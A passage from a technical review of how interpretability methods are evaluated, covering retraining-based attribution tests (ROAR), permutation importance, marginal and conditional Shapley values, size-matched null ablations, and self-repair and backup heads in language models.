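| 90% of pixels replaced, original network | 0.5% | 76.2 |
| 90% of pixels replaced, retrained network | 63.53% | 13.2 |

The retrained network's 13.2-point loss is for a network that has had the chance to adapt, and it may have learned to use pixels that the original ignored. The original network's loss can be divided into 13.2 points from missing information and 63 from the strangeness of the images only if both networks used the same information.

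Hooker and colleagues built an artificial task with sixteen input features, only four of which are related to the answer. They fitted a linear model and then removed features according to the worst possible ranking, starting with the twelve unrelated ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but stayed level with retraining until the four informative features began to disappear. They conclude that only the test with retraining correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

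The formula for the data suggests another interpretation, in which the original model does rely on the twelve unrelated features. All sixteen features share a common noise term, so a model fitted to all of them can use the unrelated twelve to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. After retraining, the model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. Both tests are then correct, because the one without retraining shows what the original model depends on and ROAR shows which features the task requires.

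### Three objections to retraining

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the explanation. They argue that if accuracy still falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network.

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give a reason to doubt this. On photographs of birds, they compared deleting random pixels with deleting one random rectangle of the same total area. With half of each image deleted, retrained accuracy was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for rectangles. With 90% deleted, it was 62% for scattered pixels and 5% for rectangles. Neither mask uses any information about a network. Rectangles reduce accuracy more because neighbouring pixels are similar, so when deletions are scattered, the remaining pixels can supply much of the missing information.

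An attribution method can therefore improve its ROAR score just by producing blurrier maps. Song and colleagues tested this by blurring existing maps, which can't add information about the network. In 76 of 81 comparisons, the blurred map scored better than the original. Many of the differences were small, and the comparisons share datasets and methods, so they amount to fewer than 81 independent tests. Still, such frequent improvement is hard to explain if ROAR measures only how well a map describes the network.

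Their proof that such a failure is possible uses an image of two pixels, each black or white at random, where the class is the colour of the left pixel. An attribution map that points to the left pixel for one network and the right pixel for another carries information about the networks. A map that always points left carries no information about either network, but it gets a better score because deleting the left pixel always removes the information that determines the class.

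The shape of a mask can also reveal the correct class. If an attribution method marks out a bird and ROAR fills the marked pixels with one colour, the retrained network can recognise the bird from its silhouette. ROAD, a fix proposed in 2022, fills each gap by interpolating between the surrounding pixels and adding noise, which makes the outline harder to detect (described in Park, Seo and colleagues, *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, 2024). *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds a ROAD test because the pattern of removed pixels can leak information. But blurry maps still have an advantage under ROAD, scoring better in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons with that test.

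Redundancy is the remaining objection to retraining. If two features carry the same information, a retrained network can use either, so removing only one has no effect on accuracy. The 63.53% accuracy with nine-tenths of the pixels removed suggests that photographs are highly redundant. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing features in stages and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, which would indicate that a whole set of redundant features had been removed. This can show that such a set exists, but not which of its features the original network used.

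### Keeping pixels instead of removing them

ROAR's most surprising result was that several popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) argue that this result is largely due to a flaw in the test. Many attribution methods give positive scores to evidence for the predicted class and negative scores to evidence for other classes. ROAR removes the highest scores first, so strongly negative pixels remain in the image.

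The vertical stroke in a handwritten 7 can count as evidence for a 1. The stroke then gets a negative score in images of sevens and stays, but gets a positive score in images of ones and is removed. A retrained network can learn that a remaining stroke means 7. Cai and colleagues call this the sign issue and prove, under simplifying assumptions, that removal makes such features more informative.

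They propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the rest. A good attribution method should then preserve accuracy. The table gives their results for integrated gradients, a widely used method, when only 10% of the pixels remain.

| Dataset | Random pixels remain | Highest-scoring 90% removed | Highest-scoring 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 78.6% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
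| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 63.3% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 60.2% | 60.7% | 72.0% |

Under ROAR, removing the pixels that integrated gradients ranks highest should reduce accuracy more than removing random pixels, but it leaves accuracy higher on all three datasets. Keeping the top-ranked pixels instead gives better accuracy than keeping random ones on all three.

Cai and colleagues also replace full retraining with fine-tuning, which starts from the original network's weights. In the fastest version, they adjust only the final layer, using a tenth of the training data and a tenth of the epochs, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining. That speed matters because each measurement in a retraining test requires a new training run. For this reason, researchers have applied such tests only at small scale, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*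 (2026), a survey of attribution methods. Freezing the other layers also partly answers the objection that retraining produces a different model, since most of the original network is unchanged. Cai and colleagues add a test that removes pixels by the absolute value of their scores, to check whether a method can also identify irrelevant pixels.

The evidence for these tests is partly circular. Cai and colleagues expected, on theoretical grounds, that integrated gradients would perform best, and they count its doing so as support for their tests. When it did no better than random on SwinT, a vision transformer, they looked for the fault in integrated gradients. Keeping pixels also doesn't prevent leakage. If the surviving pixels trace the outline of a digit, the outline helps the retrained network, and higher accuracy in this test counts in the method's favour.

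### Retraining and the Lucas critique

Economists have a related problem. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated under one policy is a poor guide to what will happen under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the new policy. Suppose employment has tended to rise when inflation was unexpectedly high. If a government tries to create jobs by permanently raising inflation, workers and firms will come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and employment will no longer rise with inflation as it did before.

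Replacing 90% of the pixels in every image is a change of policy in this sense. The original network's weights are fitted to complete photographs, and if they stay fixed under the new policy, accuracy is 0.5%. Retraining lets the weights adjust, and accuracy is then 63.5%. By Lucas's argument, the higher figure better predicts accuracy in a world where every photograph is missing 90% of its pixels.

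Retraining on masked inputs removes the need to extrapolate, but it also replaces the model under study. Interpretability researchers usually want to know how the original model uses its inputs. Similarly, an economist trying to explain last year's prices would learn little from firms that have since adapted to a different policy.

Lucas's remedy was to base forecasts on things that a policy change doesn't affect, such as people's preferences and the available technology. The counterparts for a neural network are its architecture and training procedure. A ROAR score is therefore evidence about what that architecture can learn from the altered data, rather than about one set of weights. The analogy is loose in one respect, because a network trained from scratch can't anticipate the change as people can anticipate a policy. Fine-tuning only the last layer resembles the short run in economics,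 when some behaviour adjusts and the rest stays fixed.

### Shuffling one column of a table

In a table of data, a researcher can mask a column without inventing any values, by shuffling it. Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, is the resulting increase in a trained model's error:

VI_j = Σ_i [L(y_i, f(x_i^{π,j})) − L(y_i, f(x_i))].

Here x_i is row i of the table, y_i is the correct answer for that row, f is the model and L is the error. The superscript π,j means that column j now holds a value from a random row. Each value is real, but the new row may combine values that never occur together.

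Suppose a model predicts people's arm span from their height and weight by averaging two decision trees, one using only height and the other only weight. In this invented table, all four people have arm spans equal to their heights, and both trees predict them correctly. Shuffling the weight column happens to reverse its order.

| Person | Height and arm span (cm) | Weight (kg) | Shuffled weight (kg) | Prediction after shuffling (cm) |
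|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler | 90 | 13 | 85 | 137.5 |
| Child | 130 | 28 | 50 | 145 |
| Teenager | 160 | 50 | 28 | 145 |
| Adult | 185 | 85 | 13 | 137.5 |

The average error rises from zero to 31.25 cm, and three-quarters of it comes from two impossible people, a toddler who weighs 85 kg and an adult who weighs 13 kg. Reversing the height column instead would give the same figure. But a model trained without one of the columns could use the tree for the other and make no errors. The error would rise, again to about 31 cm, only if both columns were removed before training.

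The shuffle correctly measures how this model responds to changes in the weight column alone. It doesn't show that weight helps predict arm span once height is known.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), later retitled *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*, explains why such results are common when columns are correlated. (This is Giles Hooker, not Sara Hooker, who introduced ROAR.) In one example, a medical model includes sex and pregnancy status, and shuffling produces pregnant men.

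In one simulation, an outcome was generated from ten features with known coefficients. Five of the features had a coefficient of 1, and two of these, x₁ and x₂, had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks were trained on 2,000 observations. Permutation importance should have ranked the five features equally, but it put x₁ and x₂ above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. When all the features were independent, the rankings were correct.

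The forests and the neural networks went wrong for different reasons. In regions with no data, each tree in a forest predicts the average of some distant group of observations, and which group depends on the columns the tree happened to split on. The forest's predictions there can therefore change with a column that has no effect on the outcome. When neural networks were fitted to different samples, their predictions varied more from network to network away from the data.

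Linear regression ranked the features correctly despite the correlation, but only because the true relationship was a straight line that continued unchanged outside the data. When that condition fails, shuffling can produce very large errors. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to Boston house prices. Shuffling the large-lot zoning column increased the average squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices was only 84, so the model did much worse on the shuffled data than if it had predicted the average price for every house. When the researchers restricted the shuffling to plausible combinations, the importance of zoning fell to 0.72.

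On the same data, extrapolation had little effect on the results for a random forest. A forest averages observed outcomes, so it can't predict a price outside the range of its data, whereas products of variables in a regression can become arbitrarily large. The harm from an impossible row therefore depends on how the model extrapolates.

### Staying close to the data

An alternative is to draw new values for a column from its conditional distribution, in this case the weights of people of roughly the same height. Borgonovo and colleagues do this by converting each column to a normal distribution, predicting the column from the others, and shuffling only the prediction errors. They prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula describes how the columns depend on one another. A second method with a similar guarantee, based on artificial copies of the columns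 called knockoffs, gave the zoning column an importance of 54, compared with 0.72 from the first method. Both methods aim to keep the rows realistic, so the large difference suggests that importance scores still depend heavily on how one models the relationships between columns.

Hooker and Mentch compared conditional sampling with dropping a column and retraining, and with shuffling it and retraining. In their simulation, these methods agreed on the order of the features and ranked the correlated pair lower than permutation importance did. For a linear model, conditional importance is proportional to

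β_j² · Var(x_j | the other columns),

where β_j is the column's coefficient. If height almost determines weight, the variance is tiny, and the score can be near zero even with a large coefficient. This is the right answer to the question of what a column adds to the others, but a low score doesn't show that the model ignores it.

The difference also matters in real data. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals with a random forest. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation importance but quite low when they retrained the forest after shuffling the temperature values.

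### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

Shapley values raise the same choice. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members, and researchers use them to divide a single prediction among its features. Start with no features known and reveal them one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the expected prediction when it is revealed, averaged over every possible order. The expected prediction with a set S of features known is v(S), and researchers define it in two ways:

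- marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], with the unknown features drawn without regard to the known ones
- conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S], with the unknown features drawn from cases that match the known ones.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a small example to argue for the marginal version. Two features, x₁ and x₂, are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. When both features are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

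In the conditional version, revealing x₂ before x₁ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1. Revealing it after x₁ changes nothing. The average of these two changes is 0.25, so x₂ gets half the credit although the model never uses it. In the marginal version, revealing x₂ doesn't affect the distribution of x₁, so x₂ correctly gets zero.

Janzing and colleagues give a causal argument for the marginal version. A model's inputs cause its output, however features such as height and weight are causally related in the world. Setting one input by hand doesn't change the others, so they should keep their usual distribution. In causal notation, the marginal v(S) is the expected output under do(X_S = x_S).

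But the marginal version evaluates the model on inputs that never occur, here x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0 and the reverse. We can see the consequence by comparing Janzing and colleagues' model with two others that give the same output on every input that does occur.

| Model | Conditional credit for x₁ and x₂ | Marginal credit for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0 |
| x₂ | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 and 0.5 |
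| x₁ + 10·x₁·(1 − x₂) | 0.25 and 0.25 | 3 and −2.5 |

The conditional version can't distinguish the three models because it uses only their behaviour on supported inputs. The marginal version distinguishes them, but it gives credits of 3 and −2.5 for the last model, whose output on real inputs is always 0 or 1. These large credits come entirely from the impossible input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where the output is 11. Borgonovo and colleagues found similarly outsized credits in their regression of house prices. For a house with a predicted price of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), the tax rate had a Shapley value of 448, and one of the predictions used in the calculation was about −1,000.

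### Which question each version answers

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither the marginal nor the conditional version is right in general. The marginal version is "true to the model" because it estimates the effect of setting the model's inputs by hand. The conditional version is "true to the data" because it estimates how much knowing a feature changes the expected prediction, including through other features associated with it.

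Chen and colleagues give the example of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know which inputs to change. They ranked applicants' features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then set the features to their averages one by one in each order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. That result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal Shapley value of feature i is β_i(x_i − μ_i), which is exactly how much the output falls when the feature is set to its average μ_i.

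Conditional Shapley values were better than marginal ones at finding causes in the data. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a sparse regression, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they share credit across the group. Marginal values improved similarly when the regression itself spread weight over correlated genes, so part of the conditional values' advantage came from compensating for the choice of a sparse regression.

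Sharing credit can also be useful in an audit. In a model that predicted mortality without using body mass index (BMI), BMI still received conditional credit because it is correlated with waist circumference and other inputs. This sharing could help reveal a model that excludes a protected characteristic but uses close substitutes for it.

Practice is still divided between marginal and conditional Shapley values. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) says that the most common software packages use the marginal version, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. The conditional distribution is usually unknown, so the second study estimates it with large models pretrained on tables. The predictor then no longer has to handle impossible rows, but the extrapolation problem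 moves to the pretrained models, which have to estimate which rows are possible. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that existing packages for the conditional version don't provide confidence intervals with established guarantees, and develops a method that does.

The choice among versions of Shapley values may matter less to the people who read the explanations. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (*Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, 2026) showed eight versions to 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. None of the eight improved the accuracy of decisions compared with showing no explanation, but explanations consistently made the participants more confident.

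## Disturbance size and compensation by other components

An ablation changes the input to later layers, whatever replacement value the researcher chooses. Premise 2 is that those layers process the edited state as they process natural ones. Researchers can test this premise by disturbing the network by the same amount without removing the component's information, then checking whether the damage is the same. They can also track how the remaining components change after a removal.

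### Scrambling the disturbance

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) asked how much of the damage from an ablation would result from any disturbance of the same size. They mainly studied MambaVision, an image classifier whose later stages mix attention blocks with Mamba blocks. Mamba blocks scan the image patches in order and keep a running summary. As in a transformer, each block adds its output to a residual stream.

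Let x be a block's output on one image, a vector with one number per channel, and let x̄ be its average over a reference set. Replacing x with x̄ is the same as adding

Δ = x̄ − x

to the stream. For comparison, Kousar and Zia leave x in place and add a shuffled copy of Δ, with its numbers reassigned to different channels. This is a size-matched null. It has the same length as Δ and enters the network at the same point. A second version keeps the numbers in their channels but flips the signs of about half of them, chosen at random.

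Here is an invented block with four channels:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original output x | −2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Δ, which mean ablation adds | 3 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Output after mean ablation | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Shuffled Δ | 0 | −4 | 0 | 3 |
| Output with the shuffled Δ | −2 | −2 | 4 | 4 |

Both disturbances have a length of 5. If later layers use only channel 3, mean ablation changes their input from 4 to 0, and the shuffled version has no effect. If any shift of length 5 disrupts later layers, both do the same damage.

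The difference between the two is the content effect,

C = 100 · E[correct(null) − correct(ablated)],

where "correct" is 1 if the classifier's top answer is right and 0 otherwise. If 78% of images remain correct after the real ablation and 80% after the null, C is 2 percentage points. A positive C means that the real ablation did more harm.

### Results on 50,000 photographs

Kousar and Zia tested each of the twelve mixed-stage blocks in MambaVision-T, the smallest MambaVision model, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ten different shuffles per block. The intact model classifies 82.2% of the images correctly. Ablating the first attention block lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, more than ablating any other block, so researchers running a standard study would call it the most important. Applying the shuffled disturbance at the same place lowered accuracy by 1.29 points.

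Averaged over the twelve blocks, C was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval of [−0.044, +0.016]. Before the main runs, Kousar and Zia had decided to treat any value within ±0.10 as equivalent to zero. They also ran the test on two classifiers that use only attention, to check that it could find a difference.

| Model | Average damage from one ablation | Largest extra harm from the real ablation | Blocks with a clear content effect | Average C |
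|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 1 of 12 | −0.016 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.0 | 8 of 12 | +0.071 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 4.2 | 7 of 12 | −0.108 |

(All figures except the counts are in percentage points.)

The average C makes MambaVision look more unusual than it is. Swin-T's average is also close to zero, because some of its blocks have positive effects and others negative ones. And a MambaVision block that costs 0.1 points when ablated can hardly have a content effect of a full point. Kousar and Zia therefore also scale the content effects by the damage d:

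R = √(Σ C² / Σ d²),

summed over blocks and corrected for sampling noise. R was 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. By this measure, a block's content matters about as much in MambaVision-T as in Swin-T. The main difference is that MambaVision barely suffers from losing any single block.

The effect of a disturbance depends heavily on where it enters the network. Two of MambaVision-T's ablations moved the residual stream by about the same amount, 19% of its length, but ablating the second attention block lowered performance by 0.58 points and ablating the second Mamba block lowered it by 0.08. A ranking of blocks by damage can therefore mostly reflect where the network is sensitive. That sensitivity may come from a block's type or its depth. Ablating MambaVision's blocks can't separate these explanations, because within each stage every Mamba block comes before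 every attention block.

These results also depend on the images. When Kousar and Zia added Gaussian noise to the photographs, ablating the first Mamba block lowered performance by 4.1 points more than its null did. For the first attention block, the null lowered performance by 4.0 points more than the ablation did, so averaging over blocks would hide both differences.

### What equal damage leaves open

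A C near zero doesn't prove that the ablation's damage came from the disturbance alone. The null leaves the block's output in place and adds scrambled values to it, as channel 3 in the example shows. The real ablation and the null could reduce accuracy by the same amount even if the ablation did all its damage by deleting information and the null did all its damage by spoofing later layers.

Such a coincidence is plausible for one block but less likely for twelve. Across MambaVision-T's blocks, the damage from real ablations and the damage from nulls had a rank correlation of 0.83. This supports the idea that sensitivity to disturbance drives both, but it doesn't show how much of the real damage that sensitivity causes.

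Ablating DeiT-Small's first layer caused a loss of 1.4 points, while the shuffled disturbance used as a null caused a loss of 10.1, so the null must have done harm of its own. Shuffling can move a large value into a channel where values are normally small. Flipping signs avoids this, and in MambaVision-T it gave nearly the same average C, −0.005. But sign flipping is a weaker comparison because it matches the real ablation exactly in about half the channels.

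Resample ablation, which replaces a block's output with its real output on a different image, is another candidate for a null. The replacement is a natural value for the block, but the disturbance no longer matches mean ablation in size. If outputs vary independently around their mean with variance σ², the difference between two of them has variance 2σ², so the disturbance is about √2 times as large. Resampling did clearly more damage than mean ablation in seven of the twelve blocks and clearly less in none. The ranking of the blocks was almost identical under the two methods.

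### Placebo tests in econometrics

Economists use placebo tests for a similar purpose, applying their method where the policy can't have had an effect and checking whether they still find one. In a 2010 study of California's tobacco-control programme, Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller compared cigarette sales in California with a weighted average of other states chosen to resemble it. They then repeated the analysis for 38 states without such a programme, as if each had adopted one. California's divergence from its comparison after the programme began, relative to the mismatch beforehand, was the largest of the 39. If the programme had no effect and each state were equally likely to come first, the chance of this would be 1 in 39, or 2.6%.

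Placebo tests can also expose a faulty method. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand, Esther Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan invented laws, assigned them to random American states and years, and estimated their effects on women's wages in real data. With a common way of calculating standard errors, up to 45% of the invented laws appeared to have statistically significant effects, when only about 5% should have.

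A fictitious law has a true effect of zero, so any effect the method finds is an error. A size-matched null, however, does disturb the network, so it is more like a cash grant used as a comparison for a job-training programme of the same cost. If each raises earnings by $80 a week, the training is no better than the cash at raising earnings, but it may still have worked by teaching skills. Likewise, C measures whether removing a block's content does more harm than an equally large scrambled disturbance, but not what causes the harm common to both.

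### Removing whole groups of blocks

The content of MambaVision's blocks matters much more when many of them are ablated together. Kousar and Zia ablated all six blocks of one type at once and compared the damage with the sum of the damage from ablating each separately. For the null, they used the same shuffle in every block of a stage, so the scrambled disturbances reinforce one another as much as the real ones do. With a different shuffle in each block, they would reinforce one another less.

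| Blocks in MambaVision-T | Sum of six separate ablations | All six ablated together | All six given the shuffled disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1.06 | 3.90 | 1.80 |
| Attention | 2.96 | 20.58 | 7.81 |

(Loss of accuracy in percentage points.)

Across three sizes of MambaVision, removing a whole group of blocks did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single ablations added together. With the shuffled disturbances, the ratio was only 1.4 to 2.5, so a large part of the group's effect must depend on what the blocks compute. For pairs of neighbouring blocks, however, the shuffled disturbances reproduced most of the extra damage.

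The group result could arise because the blocks carry copies of the same information, so later layers still get it when one block is removed. It could also arise because the remaining blocks change their output after the removal. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to measure the remaining components after an ablation, as they have done in language models.

### The discovery of self-repair

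The first example came from Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification (IOI), where Backup Name Movers largely made up for the loss of the Name Movers. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation after removing entire layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model. They called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

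Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text, using a million tokens for many of their models. They measured each head's direct effect (DE), which is what its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through any later component. They then defined

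self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

Each Δ is the ablated value minus the clean value. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many late heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete, and it varied widely from token to token even for a single head. On some tokens it overcompensated, so ablating the head improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation, and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

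One is the normalisation step before the final logits, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component responds, the logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE.

Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02·10 − 1.02·0.5 = −0.31. Rescaling has offset 0.19 of the lost 0.5, even though the outputs of all other components are unchanged. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

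The other mechanism is erasure, in which some neurons in later layers counteract an earlier head's output. If the head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head leaves the neuron nothing to erase, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A small number of neurons often did much of the erasing on a given prompt, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens.

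Attention heads can also compensate for an ablation. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour, called copy suppression, accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text. In the IOI task, the head lowers the logit of the name that the Name Movers are copying, but only while they are copying it.

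McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after removing the three Name Movers. The two Negative Name Movers accounted for 39% of the total increase. Unlike these heads, backup heads did not push strongly against the answer in clean runs, and they began to support it after the ablation.

Causes of self-repair include normalisation, erasing neurons, copy suppression and backup heads. Rushing and Nanda warned that some self-repair might simply be a side effect of putting a model in a state that no input produces. They had assumed that self-repair was purposeful until they found how much of it came from normalisation.

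Rushing and Nanda also give evidence that the backup heads' response is more than an artefact. On general text, these heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. They also begin copying names in the IOI task if they receive the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both types of head respond to a signal that a name needs copying, and that the Name Movers usually respond first and cancel it. On this view, ablating the Name Movers leaves the signal in place for the next head to use.

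### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general comes from the kind of fixed coupling they found between the Name Movers and later heads. An ordinary ablation can't show this, because it compares the clean model with a single altered state.

They gave four instruction-tuned models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) short statements and asked whether each was true or false. Every true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. They measured the verdict by a margin, which is the average logit of the words for the correct answer minus the average logit of the words for the wrong answer.

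In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement being tested, a′ its activation on the partner statement, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between true and false, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Every replacement value has a place on this scale, but the place depends on the pair. In this invented example, the neuron's average over all statements is 4:

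| Replacement value | Dose if the neuron is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one | Dose if it is 5.5 and 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Resampled from another true statement, 6 | +1 | +2 |
| Resampled from another false statement, 2 | −1 | −6 |
| Zero | −2 | −10 |

(Doses are for the true statement.)

Mean ablation removes exactly the true-or-false signal for the first pair. For the second, it goes far past the false statement's value, because the two activations are close together and the same shift is therefore a larger dose. In real data, Ahmad and colleagues found mean-ablation doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. In GPT-2 small, mean-ablating the output of Name Mover 9.6 gave a dose outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for Name Mover 9.9.

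### Components that oppose the signal from the start

To find out what a later component does at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues first set the core to that dose. They then replace the later component's activation with the one it has on the partner statement, where the core has received the matching dose. The resulting loss of margin is the component's contribution, E. It is positive if the component supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it. For doses from −1 to +1, they propose the law

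E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the component contributes when the core's signal is neutral and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal falls. One with a positive γ is a relay.

The table compares a neuron in Gemma, using its fitted values own = −0.195 and γ = −0.653, with a hypothetical backup that stays inactive until the core's signal is gone.

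| Dose λ | Gemma neuron's contribution | Invented backup's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (clean) | −0.85 | 0 |
| +0.5 | −0.52 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| −0.5 | +0.13 | +0.65 |
| −1 | +0.46 | +1.31 |

Both contributions rise by 1.31 between the clean run and full inversion. The Gemma neuron counts against the correct verdict in the clean run, and reducing the core's signal steadily weakens this effect until the neuron counts toward the correct verdict. A researcher who sees only the rise could miss this and call both components backups.

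The neuron's measured contribution does not follow the line exactly. In the clean model, it was −1.42 on true statements and −0.72 on false ones. At full inversion, it was +0.47 and +0.61, respectively. The final version of the law allows separate "own" values for true and false statements but uses the same γ for both.

### How well the law fits

Ahmad and colleagues chose the components to test from the models' weights alone, before running any doses. They looked for neurons and other fixed directions that raise or lower words such as "truth", "wrong" and "lie". Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. These proportions depend on how the researchers chose the directions and don't describe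 the models as a whole.

They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict new measurements at +0.5 and −0.5. The out-of-sample R², the share of variance that the predictions explained, ranged from 0.65 in Mistral to 0.91 in Llama. This is good evidence against components that switch on abruptly within this range, but weaker evidence for a straight line, because any smooth curve would predict fairly well at doses between the fitted ones. With errors measured in standard errors, a quadratic through the same three doses had about a sixth of the line's squared error, but allowing for the curvature changed γ very little.

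The weights offer some independent support. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction the core writes to matches the directions each later component reads from. γ tended to be larger when the match was closer, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The match can't predict the sign of γ.

The IOI heads provide a further check because other researchers had already identified them. The experiment gradually replaced the outputs of Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 with their outputs on the same sentence with the two names swapped. Of ten later heads, seven responded roughly linearly to the Name Movers, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head 10.7 had the strongest response, with γ = −0.89, seven times the next largest.

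Two of the exceptions were backup heads with no measurable response. The third, Negative Name Mover 11.10, had a curved response that became almost straight when the researchers controlled head 10.7 along with the Name Movers. Head 11.10 had apparently been responding to the Name Movers mostly through head 10.7.

The law holds only for doses between −1 and +1. Beyond full inversion, the responses level off and most directions soon deviate from their fitted lines. Zero ablation, and sometimes mean ablation, produces doses outside this range, and for those prompts the fitted law can't establish what the ablation did.

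### One cause or several

The dose experiments and the earlier work agree more than their conclusions suggest. An erasing neuron and a copy-suppression head are both counterweights by definition, because they oppose a signal in the clean model and weaken when it disappears. Uncontrolled doses could also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. With resampling, the dose varies with each random draw, so a component with a fixed γ would appear to compensate by a different amount each time.

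*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes the backup heads as dormant, which seems to conflict with this account. Its method removes the three Name Movers from GPT-2 small and ranks the other heads by how much more damage ablating them does than in the intact model. This ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backup heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

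The study also controlled for disturbance size by selecting, from 5,000 random sets of three heads, the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in the damage they caused, the change in the model's output, and depth. Removing these sets gave an average score of only 0.40, so the backup heads respond to losing the Name Movers in particular rather than to any disturbance of that size. Normalisation wasn't the cause either, because holding it fixed raised the score to 0.98.

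But the backup heads don't seem to have been fully dormant. In the study's own measurements, they added a total of 0.57 to the logit difference in clean runs and 1.68 after the removal. Their contribution also grew as the researchers removed more of the Name Movers, as it would under a graded rule. The law of Ahmad and colleagues can fit this pattern because a counterweight, which needs a negative γ, can still contribute positively to the clean run if "own" is large enough. If we treat removal as a dose of 0, for illustration, own = 1.68 and γ = −1.11 would reproduce both figures.

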